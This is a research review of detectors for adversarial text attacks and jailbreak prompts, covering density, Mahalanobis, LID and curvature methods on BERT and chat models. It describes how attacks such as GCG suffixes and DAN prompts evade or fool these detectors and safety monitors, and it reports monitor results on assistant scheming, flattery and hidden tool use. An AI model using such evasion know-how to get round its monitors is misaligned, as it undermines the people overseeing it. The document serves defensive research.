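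Density detection is much weaker on the short sentences of SST-2, even after both repairs. Yoo and colleagues suspect that length is the reason, but they didn't test this by shortening longer texts. A simpler method replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the prediction changes. On SST-2, it caught 80% of PWWS attacks on BERT, compared with 54% for the repaired density score. PWWS often picks rare synonyms, which can be found directly by counting word frequencies.

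The repaired detector was designed for word substitutions, but it also worked on misspellings, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.93 for both classifiers on IMDB and AG-News.

When Yoo and colleagues also counted failed attempts as adversarial, the AUC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, two attacks that often fail. Some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text, so we can't expect any detector to catch them.

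### How many alarms are real

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of 10 attacks among 10,000 normal messages. If $t$ is the share of attacks that a detector catches, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector flags 10% of normal inputs, a million inputs produce 99,900 false alarms. With the results for BERT under TextFooler, this gives:

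| Detector and dataset | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, SST-2 | 333 | 99,900 | 0.33% |
| Repaired, SST-2 | 661 | 99,900 | 0.66% |
| Plain, IMDB | 863 | 99,900 | 0.86% |
| Repaired, IMDB | 966 | 99,900 | 0.96% |
| Perfect detection | 1,000 | 99,900 | 0.99% |

The threshold matters more here than the repairs. For half of the flagged texts to be attacks, the detector would have to catch 97% of attacks while flagging only 0.1% of normal texts. The benchmark can hardly measure performance at that threshold, because each run has only about 2,000 normal IMDB texts, of which about two would be flagged.

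Even a milder imbalance affected the results of Yoo and colleagues. In a second set-up, they took attacked and normal texts from the same group, which left about one successful TF-adjusted attack for every nine normal IMDB reviews. The AUC for BERT barely changed, at 0.986, but the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.95 to 0.74.

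### Later detectors on similar tests

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) measures how deep a text lies inside its predicted class without inverting a covariance matrix. The method makes many random flat cuts through the feature space, each dividing it into two halfspaces. For each cut, it computes the share of the class's training texts that are in the same halfspace as the new text. The average of these shares is the halfspace-mass depth. A text in the middle of the class has many training texts on its side of almost any cut, while a text outside the class often has few or none.

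They compared depth with the Mahalanobis distance on nine attacks and three datasets, repeating each test with ten random selections of texts. Depth raised the average AUC from 0.888 to 0.920 for BERT and from 0.899 to 0.934 for RoBERTa. However, they describe the Mahalanobis detector without kernel PCA or MCD, so the comparison doesn't show that depth is better than the score with those repairs.

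The detectors' false positive rates are less encouraging than their AUC. To catch 90% of attacks on BERT, the depth detector had to flag 32% of normal texts on average, and the Mahalanobis detector 50%. SST-2 was again the hardest dataset, with a false positive rate that ranged from under 10% for TF-adjusted to over 70% for misspellings. For two of the attacks on IMDB, the rate varied by more than 30 percentage points between random selections of normal texts, so a result from a single selection could make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

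Zhu and colleagues found that looking for the substituted words detects word-substitution attacks better than the density score does. Their detector uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise words that another model has replaced, to pick out the five most suspicious words. It hides those words, runs the classifier again, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction changes sharply. On BERT, the detector had a higher AUC than the repaired density score in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The exception was TF-adjusted on IMDB, where the density score had an AUC of 0.980 and the detector 0.965.

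This method also needs no access to the classifier's features. But ELECTRA's training task closely resembles the attacks in the test, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whole-sentence paraphrases or SST-2. A density score requires no assumption about how the attacker altered the text, so it could have an advantage against unfamiliar attacks.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) also uses individual words, together with the stability of a text's features. In its experiments, altered words were harder to find when there were more of them. With one to six changes, ranking words by the classifier's gradients placed more than 80% of the altered words in the top 20. Ranking by attention found fewer than 40% in the most heavily altered texts.

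### Attacks that continue into the wrong class

The benchmark attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which favours a density detector because density rises again further inside the wrong class. Yoo and colleagues therefore tested attacks that continue until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability above 90%. On IMDB, the AUC of the repaired detector fell by about 3 points for BERT and by 5 or more for RoBERTa:

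| Attack and classifier | Original attack | Stronger attack | Stronger attack, adjusted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 0.977 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.945 |
| PWWS, BERT | 0.952 | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.945 |

Briefly retraining the classifier on 80 attacked texts of the original kind recovered between a quarter and two thirds of the loss and left its accuracy on normal texts almost unchanged. However, the method then needs attack examples, which it did not before.

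The stronger attacks altered more words, so the method that replaces rare words detected them more easily. Against PWWS on RoBERTa, its AUC rose above that of the unadjusted density score (0.953 versus 0.920). Attacks that pushed a text completely into the wrong class evaded the density detector, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and were less similar to the originals. Combining a density score with a check of the wording would therefore be harder to evade than either method alone.

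### Whether attacked text leaves the normal region

These results show that attacked texts usually have a low density for their predicted class, but this doesn't establish the departure assumption, which is that their features have left the surface on which normal texts lie.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested this more directly. They trained a generative network to produce feature vectors like those of natural texts, and used its possible outputs to approximate the surface. For each new text, they generated candidate vectors and measured the distance from the text's features to the closest candidate. They did this for normal IMDB reviews, for reviews altered by BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose substitute words, and for reviews in which they replaced the same share of words with random synonyms.

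In BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the attacked reviews lay clearly further from the surface than the normal ones. Reviews with random synonyms lay at almost the same distance as the normal ones. This is the most useful control in the literature on text, because it shows that clumsy word changes alone are not enough to move a text away from the surface.

But the control does not rule out another explanation, because random synonyms rarely change the classifier's prediction, while every successful attack does. The attacked reviews may stand out because they lie in the gap between two classes, and a normal review that the classifier gets wrong might stand out in the same way. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacked texts with unaltered texts for which the classifier is equally uncertain.

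There is good evidence that position between the classes explains much of the detectors' success. Colombo and colleagues also ran their detectors on the logits, the scores that the classifier converts into class probabilities. IMDB and SST-2 have two logits each, and AG-News has four. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on the logits than on the full features of BERT, with an average AUC of 0.901 against 0.888. The depth detector did about equally well on both, at 0.919 and 0.920. Reducing the features to two or four numbers should have destroyed most of the signal if attacks were detectable mainly because they left a surface in a space of 768 dimensions.

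The results for Yoo and colleagues' stronger attacks are harder to interpret. The AUC stayed at 0.92 or above even though the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of more than 90%, so the detector doesn't only flag texts on the decision boundary. But the classifier may give most normal texts an even higher probability, which would make 90% unusual. The detector missed attacks that moved texts all the way into the wrong class, as we would expect if the score depends on class membership.

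Nguyen and Luu also used their surface to defend classifiers, replacing a text's features with the closest generated candidate before classification. BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 2.3% to 44.2%, and RoBERTa's from 1.0% to 66.8%, with no loss on normal texts. This fits the idea that attacked features lie off the surface and that moving them back undoes the attack. But the method draws its candidates at random, and randomness alone may disrupt an attack that works by trial and error. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) cites studies in which randomly changing the input made a large share of adversarial texts ineffective.

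The defence worked only when the generative network could produce several separate surfaces. Restricting the network to one connected surface reduced BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack from 33.7% to 4.3%. This supports modelling each class separately, at least for fine-tuned features.

The distance between an attacked text's features and normal features also depends on the layer. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, approximated the surface of normal features in each layer by the directions with the most variance, then measured how much of an attacked text's features these directions failed to reproduce. In BERT and RoBERTa, this error grew steadily with depth on three datasets, while the intrinsic dimension fell. They argue that a lower-dimensional surface leaves more directions in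 which an attack can depart from it. This is another argument for using the last layer of fine-tuned encoders.

In three decoder-only models, the pattern across layers was roughly reversed, with higher errors in the early layers. That comparison is less clear because the attacks were token strings appended to harmful requests, while the reference texts came from a different collection, so some of the error may reflect the requests' unusual subject or format. A flat approximation also can't distinguish a text that has left a curved surface from one that has moved along it.

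Kernel PCA and ordinary PCA both concentrate on the leading directions, but signs of an attack may lie in other directions. Raina and Gales (2022) argue in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* that a classifier compresses the information it needs into a few leading directions. An attack has to change these to flip the label, but it also leaves a residue in directions of middling variance, which the classifier ignores. They detect this residue with a linear classifier trained on attacked texts. On many tasks, this detector outperformed those borrowed from image classification, including the Mahalanobis distance.

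This is consistent with the success of the 100 components. Without attacked examples, a density score can't separate the residue from noise, so removing the residual directions may help it more than it hurts. The residue is better evidence than the class-based scores of a departure from the leading directions, but it depends on attacks being similar to those used in training.

### Plain KDE on transformer features

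No published study appears to have tested Feinman and colleagues' plain KDE detector on adversarial text using features from a fine-tuned transformer. Raina and Gales mention it among detectors developed for images but tested two others, and the only density models in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark are Gaussian.

Mahdavi, Keivandarian and Carvalho (2023) proposed such a detector for BERT in *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification*, a position paper with no experiments. They suggest fine-tuning BERT with an additional objective that pushes the means of the two closest classes apart. The emptier space between classes should make attacked texts easier to recognise. This objective depends only on the distance between the means and doesn't limit the spread within each class. Multiplying all features by 10 would make the squared distance 100 times as large without separating the classes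 any better.

The kernel PCA results give some reason for optimism about KDE, because they show that the heights of the bumps contain enough information to detect most attacks on long texts. But KDE adds the heights with equal weights, which may lose some of this information. In the image experiments of Järve and colleagues, KDE did worse than a single bell-shaped distribution on every dataset. The result might differ for fine-tuned text features, because examples of each predicted class group closely together and KDE could use a separate reference set for each class. Testing this would take little new work, because the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues already supplies the attacked texts.

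## Local intrinsic dimensionality applied to attacked text and jailbreak prompts

In published tests, detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) catch most attacks on long film reviews and nearly all jailbreak prompts. But the theory behind them is weaker for text than for images, and the jailbreak detector may be detecting which dataset a prompt comes from rather than whether it is an attack.

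### Why the argument for images doesn't carry over

Ma and colleagues' argument depends on an attack being able to change every pixel by any small amount. If an attack moved an MNIST digit in a random direction, on average less than 1% (6/784) of the squared distance would lie along the roughly six-dimensional surface of normal digits, and the rest would lead away from it.

An attacker who edits a text must choose from a finite list of edits. In a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes per word, there are 200 ways to replace one word and 19,000 ways to replace two. Each edited sentence has one fixed feature vector, which the attacker can't move slightly further in a useful direction.

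A finite list doesn't guarantee that the attack stays on the surface, because the 200 single-word edits could move the features in up to 200 directions, while normal texts vary in perhaps 20. But there is no longer a reason to expect these directions to lead off the surface. If every substitute is a word that people would use in that place, all 200 sentences are normal text, and each should lie close to the surface.

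Text with unnatural edits, such as misspellings or ill-fitting synonyms, could still plausibly have a high LID. If so, harmless texts with similar errors should also score high. LID could also plausibly be high for any text whose features lie between two classes, in which case unaltered texts that are hard to classify should score high too.

The image argument fits jailbreak prompts even less well, because many are not altered versions of a harmless prompt and so have no original surface to leave. We can only expect them to differ from the prompts in the reference set, so the result depends on which prompts the researchers include in that set.

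### Twelve LID values from BERT

Liu and colleagues adapted Ma and colleagues' detector to text. They fine-tuned BERT-base on IMDB reviews and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then used misspellings, word substitutions and back-translation to attack the test texts that BERT had classified correctly.

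Like the image detector, the text detector is a logistic regression that takes one LID value per layer. It separates attacked texts from their originals, and each LID value is estimated from the first token's vector in one of BERT's 12 layers. The regression was trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest. Half of the examples were attacked texts and half were originals, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

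They also built a detector from nearest-neighbour distances. For each new text, it finds the closest training example with the same predicted label and records the distance. It repeats this with features from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART, and a logistic regression combines the four distances. For comparison, the table includes DISP, which looks for altered words and tries to restore them, and the method that replaces rare words with common synonyms:

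| Detector | Misspellings, IMDB | Words, IMDB | Back-translation, IMDB | Misspellings, MultiNLI | Words, MultiNLI | Back-translation, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, 12 layers of BERT | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbour, BERT only | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbour, four models | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DISP | 0.89 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.61 | – |
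| Replacing rare words | – | 0.80 | – | – | 0.61 | – |

LID was the best detector of word substitutions on IMDB, with an average accuracy of 0.89, but the worst on MultiNLI, where its average of 0.64 was not far above guessing. Liu and colleagues compared its average across both datasets, about 0.77, with published results for images, most of which were near or above 0.90, and concluded that attacks on text are harder to detect. The IMDB average alone, however, is close to the image results.

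Misspellings were easier to detect than word substitutions on both datasets, as we would expect if strange wording raises the LID. The misspelling attack could make up to 256 character edits in a single review, which would also make it easier to detect. However, a trained detector's accuracy doesn't show whether attacked texts had a higher or lower LID than their originals.

The experiment also lacks harmless texts with random edits, which would correspond to the noisy images in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the detector may react to any editing. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two groups using the probability a language model assigns to each text, but this did no better than guessing. However, that score multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so it mostly reflects the text's length and is a poor measure of how natural the wording is.

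Another result suggests the attacks differ in how much they damage a text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again with a different random seed and gave it the texts that had fooled the first version. It correctly classified 70% of the IMDB reviews with substituted words, but only 18% of the back-translated ones. RoBERTa correctly classified 87% and 32%. Word substitutions therefore mostly exploited peculiarities of one trained model. Most back-translated reviews also misled the other two models, perhaps because translation had changed or blurred the sentiment of many of them, which may also be why they were easy to detect.

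### Nearest neighbours as a substitute for density

The BERT-only nearest-neighbour detector is the closest published test of plain KDE on attacked text, because a KDE with a very narrow kernel ranks inputs the same way. Its accuracy of 0.89 on misspelled reviews and 0.91 on back-translated ones suggests that plain KDE could also work on long texts.

LID clearly outperformed the nearest-neighbour detector only for word substitutions on IMDB (0.84 against 0.75) and misspellings on MultiNLI (0.73 against 0.61). We can't attribute the advantage to dimension, because LID used 12 layers and the nearest-neighbour detector used one feature vector. A fair comparison would give both detectors the same layers.

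LID and nearest-neighbour distance also measure different things. LID depends only on the ratios of the distances to a text's neighbours, although Liu and colleagues explain a low LID as a sign that those neighbours are compact. If attacked texts are further from all normal texts by the same factor, only the nearest-neighbour detector can detect the difference.

### Why the sentence pairs are harder

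Liu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on MultiNLI to their choice of test set, the "mismatched" part, which comes from different sources than the training examples. If the nearest training examples are from a different kind of text, even a normal sentence pair may look isolated, which would violate the reference assumption.

The datasets differ in other ways, though. An IMDB review has 262 words on average and a MultiNLI pair has 34. BERT classified 92.9% of the reviews correctly but only 82.0% of the pairs, so the space between classes is probably less empty for MultiNLI. The detector also had fewer attacks to learn from on MultiNLI, with 3,240 successful word substitutions compared with 9,627 on IMDB.

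Yoo and colleagues' density score also did worst on short texts, the SST-2 sentences, even though these come from the same source as its training data. Short length, or something correlated with it, may therefore be enough to explain much of the difference. MultiNLI also has a matched test set, which uses the same task but draws on sources that appear in the training data. Running the detector on both test sets would show how much the change of source matters.

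### Why token-level LID failed on jailbreak prompts

In *CURVALID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied LID to prompts for chat models. They first tried a token-level version, which treats each word in a prompt as a point and the prompt's other words as its possible neighbours. They computed each word's LID from RoBERTa's vectors and averaged the values over the prompt.

The tests used four benign collections of prompts and four adversarial ones. The benign ones were Orca (instructions and questions), MMLU (exam questions), AlpacaEval (everyday requests) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Among the adversarial ones, SAP and DAN contain jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, while each GCG prompt is a harmful request followed by a string of tokens found by a search algorithm. MathAttack changes the wording of maths problems to make a model answer them wrongly,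 so its prompts are adversarial but not jailbreaks.

| Collection | Type | Average token-level LID | Standard deviation | Average without stop words and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | benign | 9.8 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| MMLU | benign | 9.2 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| AlpacaEval | benign | 13.1 | 104.6 | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | benign | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| SAP | adversarial | 12.1 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| DAN | adversarial | 24.5 | 244.7 | 7.2 |
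| MathAttack | adversarial | 9.0 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| GCG | adversarial | 8.4 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

The average estimates for adversarial and benign collections overlap, and in two collections the spread is many times larger than the average. Yung and colleagues found that the most common nearest neighbours were punctuation and stop words such as "the" and "to", so the distances depended mainly on words that occur in every prompt. Removing stop words and punctuation made the estimates much steadier. Three adversarial collections then had higher averages than all the benign ones, but MathAttack did not, and the differences were too small to classify individual prompts reliably.

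LID estimators also generally need hundreds of neighbours, according to Amsaleg and colleagues, and prompts contain far fewer words than that. Half of the benign prompts had fewer than about 106 characters, or roughly 20 words, so even five neighbours made up about a quarter or more of the words in those prompts.

Estimating a single dimension for all the words in a prompt didn't help either. This global dimension correlated at 0.92 with the prompt's length, so it mostly measured length. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, used a different estimator of dimension within a text and found it stable only for longer texts. They left out texts under 150 tokens, a cutoff that would exclude a large share of the benign prompts here.

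*Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in LLMs* explains that the dimension within a prompt captures how its tokens relate to one another, whereas the dimension of last-token vectors from many prompts reflects the content of those prompts. A detector has to determine whether a prompt is unusual, which requires comparing it with other prompts, and the dimension within a single prompt doesn't provide that comparison.

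### Prompt-level LID step by step

Yung and colleagues therefore computed one LID per prompt, using the features of a small network trained for this purpose:

1. Convert each prompt into word vectors from a pretrained model, usually RoBERTa. Pad the prompts to the same length and standardise the vectors.
2. Train a small convolutional network, which looks for patterns in three words at a time, to tell which of the four benign collections a benign prompt comes from.
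3. Run benign and adversarial prompts through this network, take the 128 numbers from the layer before its output as the feature vector, and estimate the LID from the nearest neighbours.
4. Compute a "text curvature" for each pair of consecutive words in the network's two convolutional layers, and average it over the prompt.
5. Train a second network on the LID and the two curvature values to separate benign from adversarial prompts.

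For consecutive word vectors $u$ and $v$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, the curvature is

$$\frac{\theta}{1/\|u\| + 1/\|v\|}$$

Curvature is high when the direction changes sharply between words with long vectors. Yung and colleagues take this as a sign of an abrupt change in meaning, and found that average curvature was about 33% to 46% higher for adversarial prompts.

LID separated the groups much more clearly, with an average of 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. Unlike the accuracies for BERT, these averages confirm the predicted direction. The table includes two detectors that learn only from benign prompts in the last step. Local outlier factor compares how sparse the data are around a point and around its neighbours, and isolation forest measures how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest:

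| Final step | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on attacks, LID and curvature | 100% | 1.6% | 0.992 |
| Network trained on attacks, LID only | 93% | 1.3% | 0.958 |
| Local outlier factor, no attacks in training | 84% | 4.7% | 0.909 |
| Isolation forest, no attacks in training | 90% | 9.0% | 0.907 |

Curvature from either layer alone gave an accuracy of only 0.78, so detection depends mostly on LID. The results from training without attacks better indicate performance on new kinds of attack. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, even the best detector would produce about 16 false alarms for every attack.

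The detector uses no information from the chat model it protects. This makes it easy to use with any model, but also means its score can't depend on whether a prompt would succeed against the protected one.

### Checking the formula for the moment estimator

Yung and colleagues estimate LID with the method of moments, one of several estimators that Amsaleg and colleagues proposed in 2015. It chooses the dimension at which the theoretical average distance equals the observed one. As before, let the probability that a neighbour within radius $w$ lies within distance $r$ be $(r/w)^m$. The average of the $j$th power of the distance, called the $j$th moment, is then

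$$\mu_j = \int_0^w r^j\,\frac{m}{w}\left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{m-1} dr = \frac{m\,w^j}{m+j}$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{j\,\mu_j}{w^j - \mu_j} = -j\,\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j - w^j}$$

The definition in *CURVALID* has the same form, with $k$ in place of $j$:

$$\mathrm{PromptLID} = -k\,\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k - w^k}$$

This formula is correct if $k$ is the order of the moment and $w^k$ is a power. But Yung and colleagues define $k$ as the number of nearest neighbours, $\mu_k$ as the average distance to them and $w^k$ as the distance to the $k$th neighbour. With those definitions, it gives $k$ times the first-moment estimate.

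In the earlier example, the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average distance is 2.5, so the first-moment estimate is $2.5/(4-2.5) = 1.7$. The average squared distance is 7.5, so the second-moment estimate is $2 \times 7.5/(16-7.5) = 1.8$. Both are close to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.7. The printed definition gives the first-moment estimate multiplied by the number of neighbours, which is $4 \times 1.67 = 6.7$. With 20 neighbours, a true dimension of 5 would come out at about 100.

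The mistake is probably confined to the definition. The pseudocode in the same paper uses the first-moment estimator, which divides the average distance $a$ by $w - a$, without the factor $k$. *Class MOMEstimator*, the documentation for this method in the data-mining library ELKI, also specifies the first moment. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the averages of 3.5 and 19.5 are on the usual scale. Even if they didn't, the constant factor $k$ wouldn't change the order of the scores.

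The formula may also explain why token-level LID varied so widely. If the average distance is only 1% below the largest, the estimate is $0.99/0.01 = 99$. A few short prompts with nearly equal distances between their words could produce standard deviations above 100.

### Attacks or data sources

The detector may be distinguishing prompts by their source collection rather than by whether they are attacks. Its first network learns to classify benign prompts by collection, so these prompts should form four clusters in its features. A harmless prompt from any other source could land between or outside these clusters as easily as an attack could, and its neighbours there would be at similar distances, giving it a high LID.

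Each adversarial collection also has conspicuous features that have nothing to do with whether the attack works. All the GCG prompts, for example, seem to share one ending, because Yung and colleagues generated a universal suffix and used it with 349 harmful requests. The last column of the table lists harmless prompts that would make a fairer comparison:

| Adversarial collection | What else sets the prompts apart | Harmless prompts for comparison |
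|---|---|---|
| MathAttack | They are maths word problems | The original problems |
| GCG | They end in a string of odd tokens | Harmless requests with a similar string |
| DAN | They instruct a chatbot how to behave | Harmless role-play instructions |
| SAP | They ask for writing on a few harmful themes | Harmless writing tasks on the same themes |
| MultiJail | They are not in English | Harmless questions in the same languages |

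The detector reached an accuracy of 0.994 on MultiJail, a collection of harmful questions in several languages. However, Yung and colleagues compared these questions with benign prompts in English, so a program that flagged every non-English prompt would have done about as well. The result therefore isn't evidence that the detector recognises attacks in other languages.

Some of their other experiments count against the simplest version of this objection, that the detector flags everything from an unfamiliar source. When they trained it with only Orca and MMLU as benign data and tested it on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, it flagged only 5.9% of the benign prompts. But that was up from 1.6%, and the rate for TruthfulQA was 8.1%. The new prompts were also ordinary questions and requests, much like those in the training data, and not stories or role-play.

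Clumsy wording and length don't explain the result either. Yung and colleagues had a chat model misspell one word in every sentence of the benign prompts, and the detector still accepted 98.5% of them. Accuracy barely changed, to 0.990, when they left out benign prompts shorter than the median, although this cutoff doesn't exactly match the lengths of the two groups.

An experiment with word order suggests the opposite. Yung and colleagues had a chat model rearrange the words in every sentence of the adversarial prompts, and the detector still caught 98.7% of the prompts. They acknowledge that the new order may have stopped some prompts from working as attacks. If it did, the detector was reacting to something that remained, such as the vocabulary or the subject.

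Differences in genre make the objection more plausible. Pedashenko and colleagues found that average dimension within a text was 7.5 to 8 for scientific writing, 8 to 9 for encyclopedic and news writing, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinions and fiction. The order was nearly the same with three language models. Dimension rose with the variety of the vocabulary and fell with repetition between sentences. These results clearly show that dimension varies among harmless texts, although they measure it within a text, while the detector uses prompt-level LID. A jailbreak that places a request inside a story might stand out from exam questions simply because it is a story.

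The most informative test would vary the request and its wrapping separately, by presenting harmful and harmless requests both plainly and inside the same jailbreak template. If LID is high for both kinds of request inside the template, the detector is responding to the template. If LID is high for harmful requests even without the template, it is responding to the subject. The scores would be evidence of an attack only if harmful requests inside the template scored higher than either the template or the harmful subject alone would predict.

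The problem extends beyond LID. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which examines how a model's features separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, points out that good average detection does not explain the geometry behind it. It also raises the question of which geometric patterns remain when the benchmark changes.

### Work from 2026

LID estimates from small reference batches usually reflect the data as a whole. *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (2026) proposes reusing the nearest distances from earlier batches, which makes the neighbourhood more local without searching all the data. For a text detector, this would reduce the sampling problem but not the confusion between attacks and sources.

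*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still compares a prompt with benign neighbours but doesn't use LID. It tracks how the ranking of a prompt's nearest benign neighbours changes across the chat model's layers. The reasoning is that a jailbreak prompt starts out resembling a malicious request but the model ends up treating it as acceptable, so its neighbourhood should shift, while a benign prompt should stay near the same kind of neighbour.

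The tests included harmless prompts that look malicious, a kind of control that the LID experiments lack. Across four models and ten attacks, the method caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of benign prompts and 2% of the malicious-looking ones. When attackers adapted their prompts to evade detection, the features of jailbreak and benign prompts became practically inseparable in any single layer, but the method still caught 85% of the attacks from changes across layers. An LID detector that uses all layers might also benefit from these changes, although it records only the pattern of distances to neighbours in each layer, not which prompts the neighbours are.

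## Density scores on a general-purpose model with no class labels

A fine-tuned classifier assigns every input to a class, so a density detector can compare the input with a compact group of similar texts. The classifier's training set also defines what is normal. A chat model has no classes and no training set that defines normal input, and people ask it about almost anything. The designer has to choose a reference set, and one density usually has to cover all of it, which makes the reference assumption much harder to satisfy.

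### What the class labels did

Suppose one coordinate separates two kinds of harmless prompt. Coding questions average −10 on it and recipe requests average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, so no harmless prompt lies near 0. A single Gaussian fitted to equal numbers of both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+1} \approx 10.05$. An attack at 0 then gets the highest possible density, 1.6 times that of a typical coding question. With labels, we could fit a Gaussian to the coding questions alone, and the attack would lie 10 standard deviations from their mean.

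The same thing happens with hundreds of coordinates. With 768 independent ones, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal text averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. An attack that lies in the empty middle but is otherwise typical scores 767 under the single Gaussian, which is almost exactly average. Under a Gaussian fitted to coding questions alone, it scores 867, or 2.5 standard deviations above average.

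KDE and nearest-neighbour methods don't assume a single bell-shaped distribution, so they can in principle detect the gap. But without class labels, KDE gives lower scores to rare topics. The original image detector divides its sum by the number of examples in the predicted class, so belonging to a small class doesn't lower an example's score. When a single sum covers the whole reference set, a topic that makes up 0.1% of the set scores 500 times lower than an equally compact topic that makes up half of it.

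Clustering the reference prompts and fitting a density to each cluster would restore some of what the labels provided. However, a harmless prompt on a new topic would still not belong to any cluster.

### Choosing what counts as normal

The reference set could come from the model's pretraining text, the conversations its developer used in later training, or the traffic of a particular service. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, point out that developers often keep training data private, and that the data are so broad that texts outside them are hard to find. Training in several phases also makes it unclear which data define normal text.

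Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by controlling the later training data themselves. They fine-tuned guard models, which judge whether a conversation is safe, on safe and unsafe examples that left out certain known failures. Then they fitted one Gaussian to the safe conversations, using the last token's vector from the guard model's final hidden layer. The monitor adds a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's own score and flags 1% of safe conversations like those in training. The table shows the share of conversations it flagged with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

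| Test conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, like those in training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming by the assistant | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
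| Harmless, translated into Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The distance helped detect every kind of failure, most of all jailbreaks. But the monitor flagged a larger share of harmless Swahili conversations than of any harmful group. A threshold that limits false alarms to 1% on familiar conversations evidently does not do so on unfamiliar ones.

When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, the false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the average share caught across the eight harmful groups stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can matter because they increase the variance in the direction that separates Swahili from English. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 English conversations, and Swahili ones lie 100 standard deviations away in one direction, which adds 10,000 to their squared distance. With 20 Swahili examples, the variance in that direction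 rises from 1 to about $1 + 0.0005 \times 100^2 = 6$, and the amount added to the squared distance falls to about 1,700.

This makes false positives easy to correct once somebody has noticed them. But widening the Gaussian in one direction also makes the monitor less likely to flag attacks in that direction. The benchmark has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the repaired monitor would still catch them.

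The monitor had the opposite problem with insecure code. It flagged fewer than 2% of these conversations, although Feng and colleagues had included them as an example of highly unfamiliar data. They suggest that a model's features can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training. When they plotted the features of a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and many unfamiliar ones lay close to it. A small distance therefore doesn't mean that the model was trained on similar conversations.

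Fine-tuning still helped overall. The guard model alone caught 38.8% on average across the eight harmful groups in the table. Adding the distance on frozen features from the pretrained model raised this to 39.3–40.0%, depending on the pooling method. Only the distance on the guard model's own last-token features raised it to 44.8%. The useful density score therefore came from a model trained on safe and unsafe labels, although the Gaussian was fitted only to safe conversations.

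At a stricter threshold, which flagged 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the advantage almost disappeared. The guard model alone flagged an average of 33.7% of conversations across the harmful groups, and adding the distance raised this to 34.9%. The result at this threshold matters because attacks are rare in most services.

### Unusual prompts and adversarial prompts

A density score measures how unusual a prompt is, which is only indirectly related to whether it is an attack. A harmless prompt, such as a long code file or a question in a rare language, may have few neighbours in the reference set. A jailbreak written in fluent English and presented as a request for a short story may have many harmless neighbours.

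Some harmless prompts also share vocabulary with attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* gives the example of asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake. A shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods is even harder to judge, because a thief could ask it in almost the same words. A reference set would need many such prompts before their density scores fell in the normal range.

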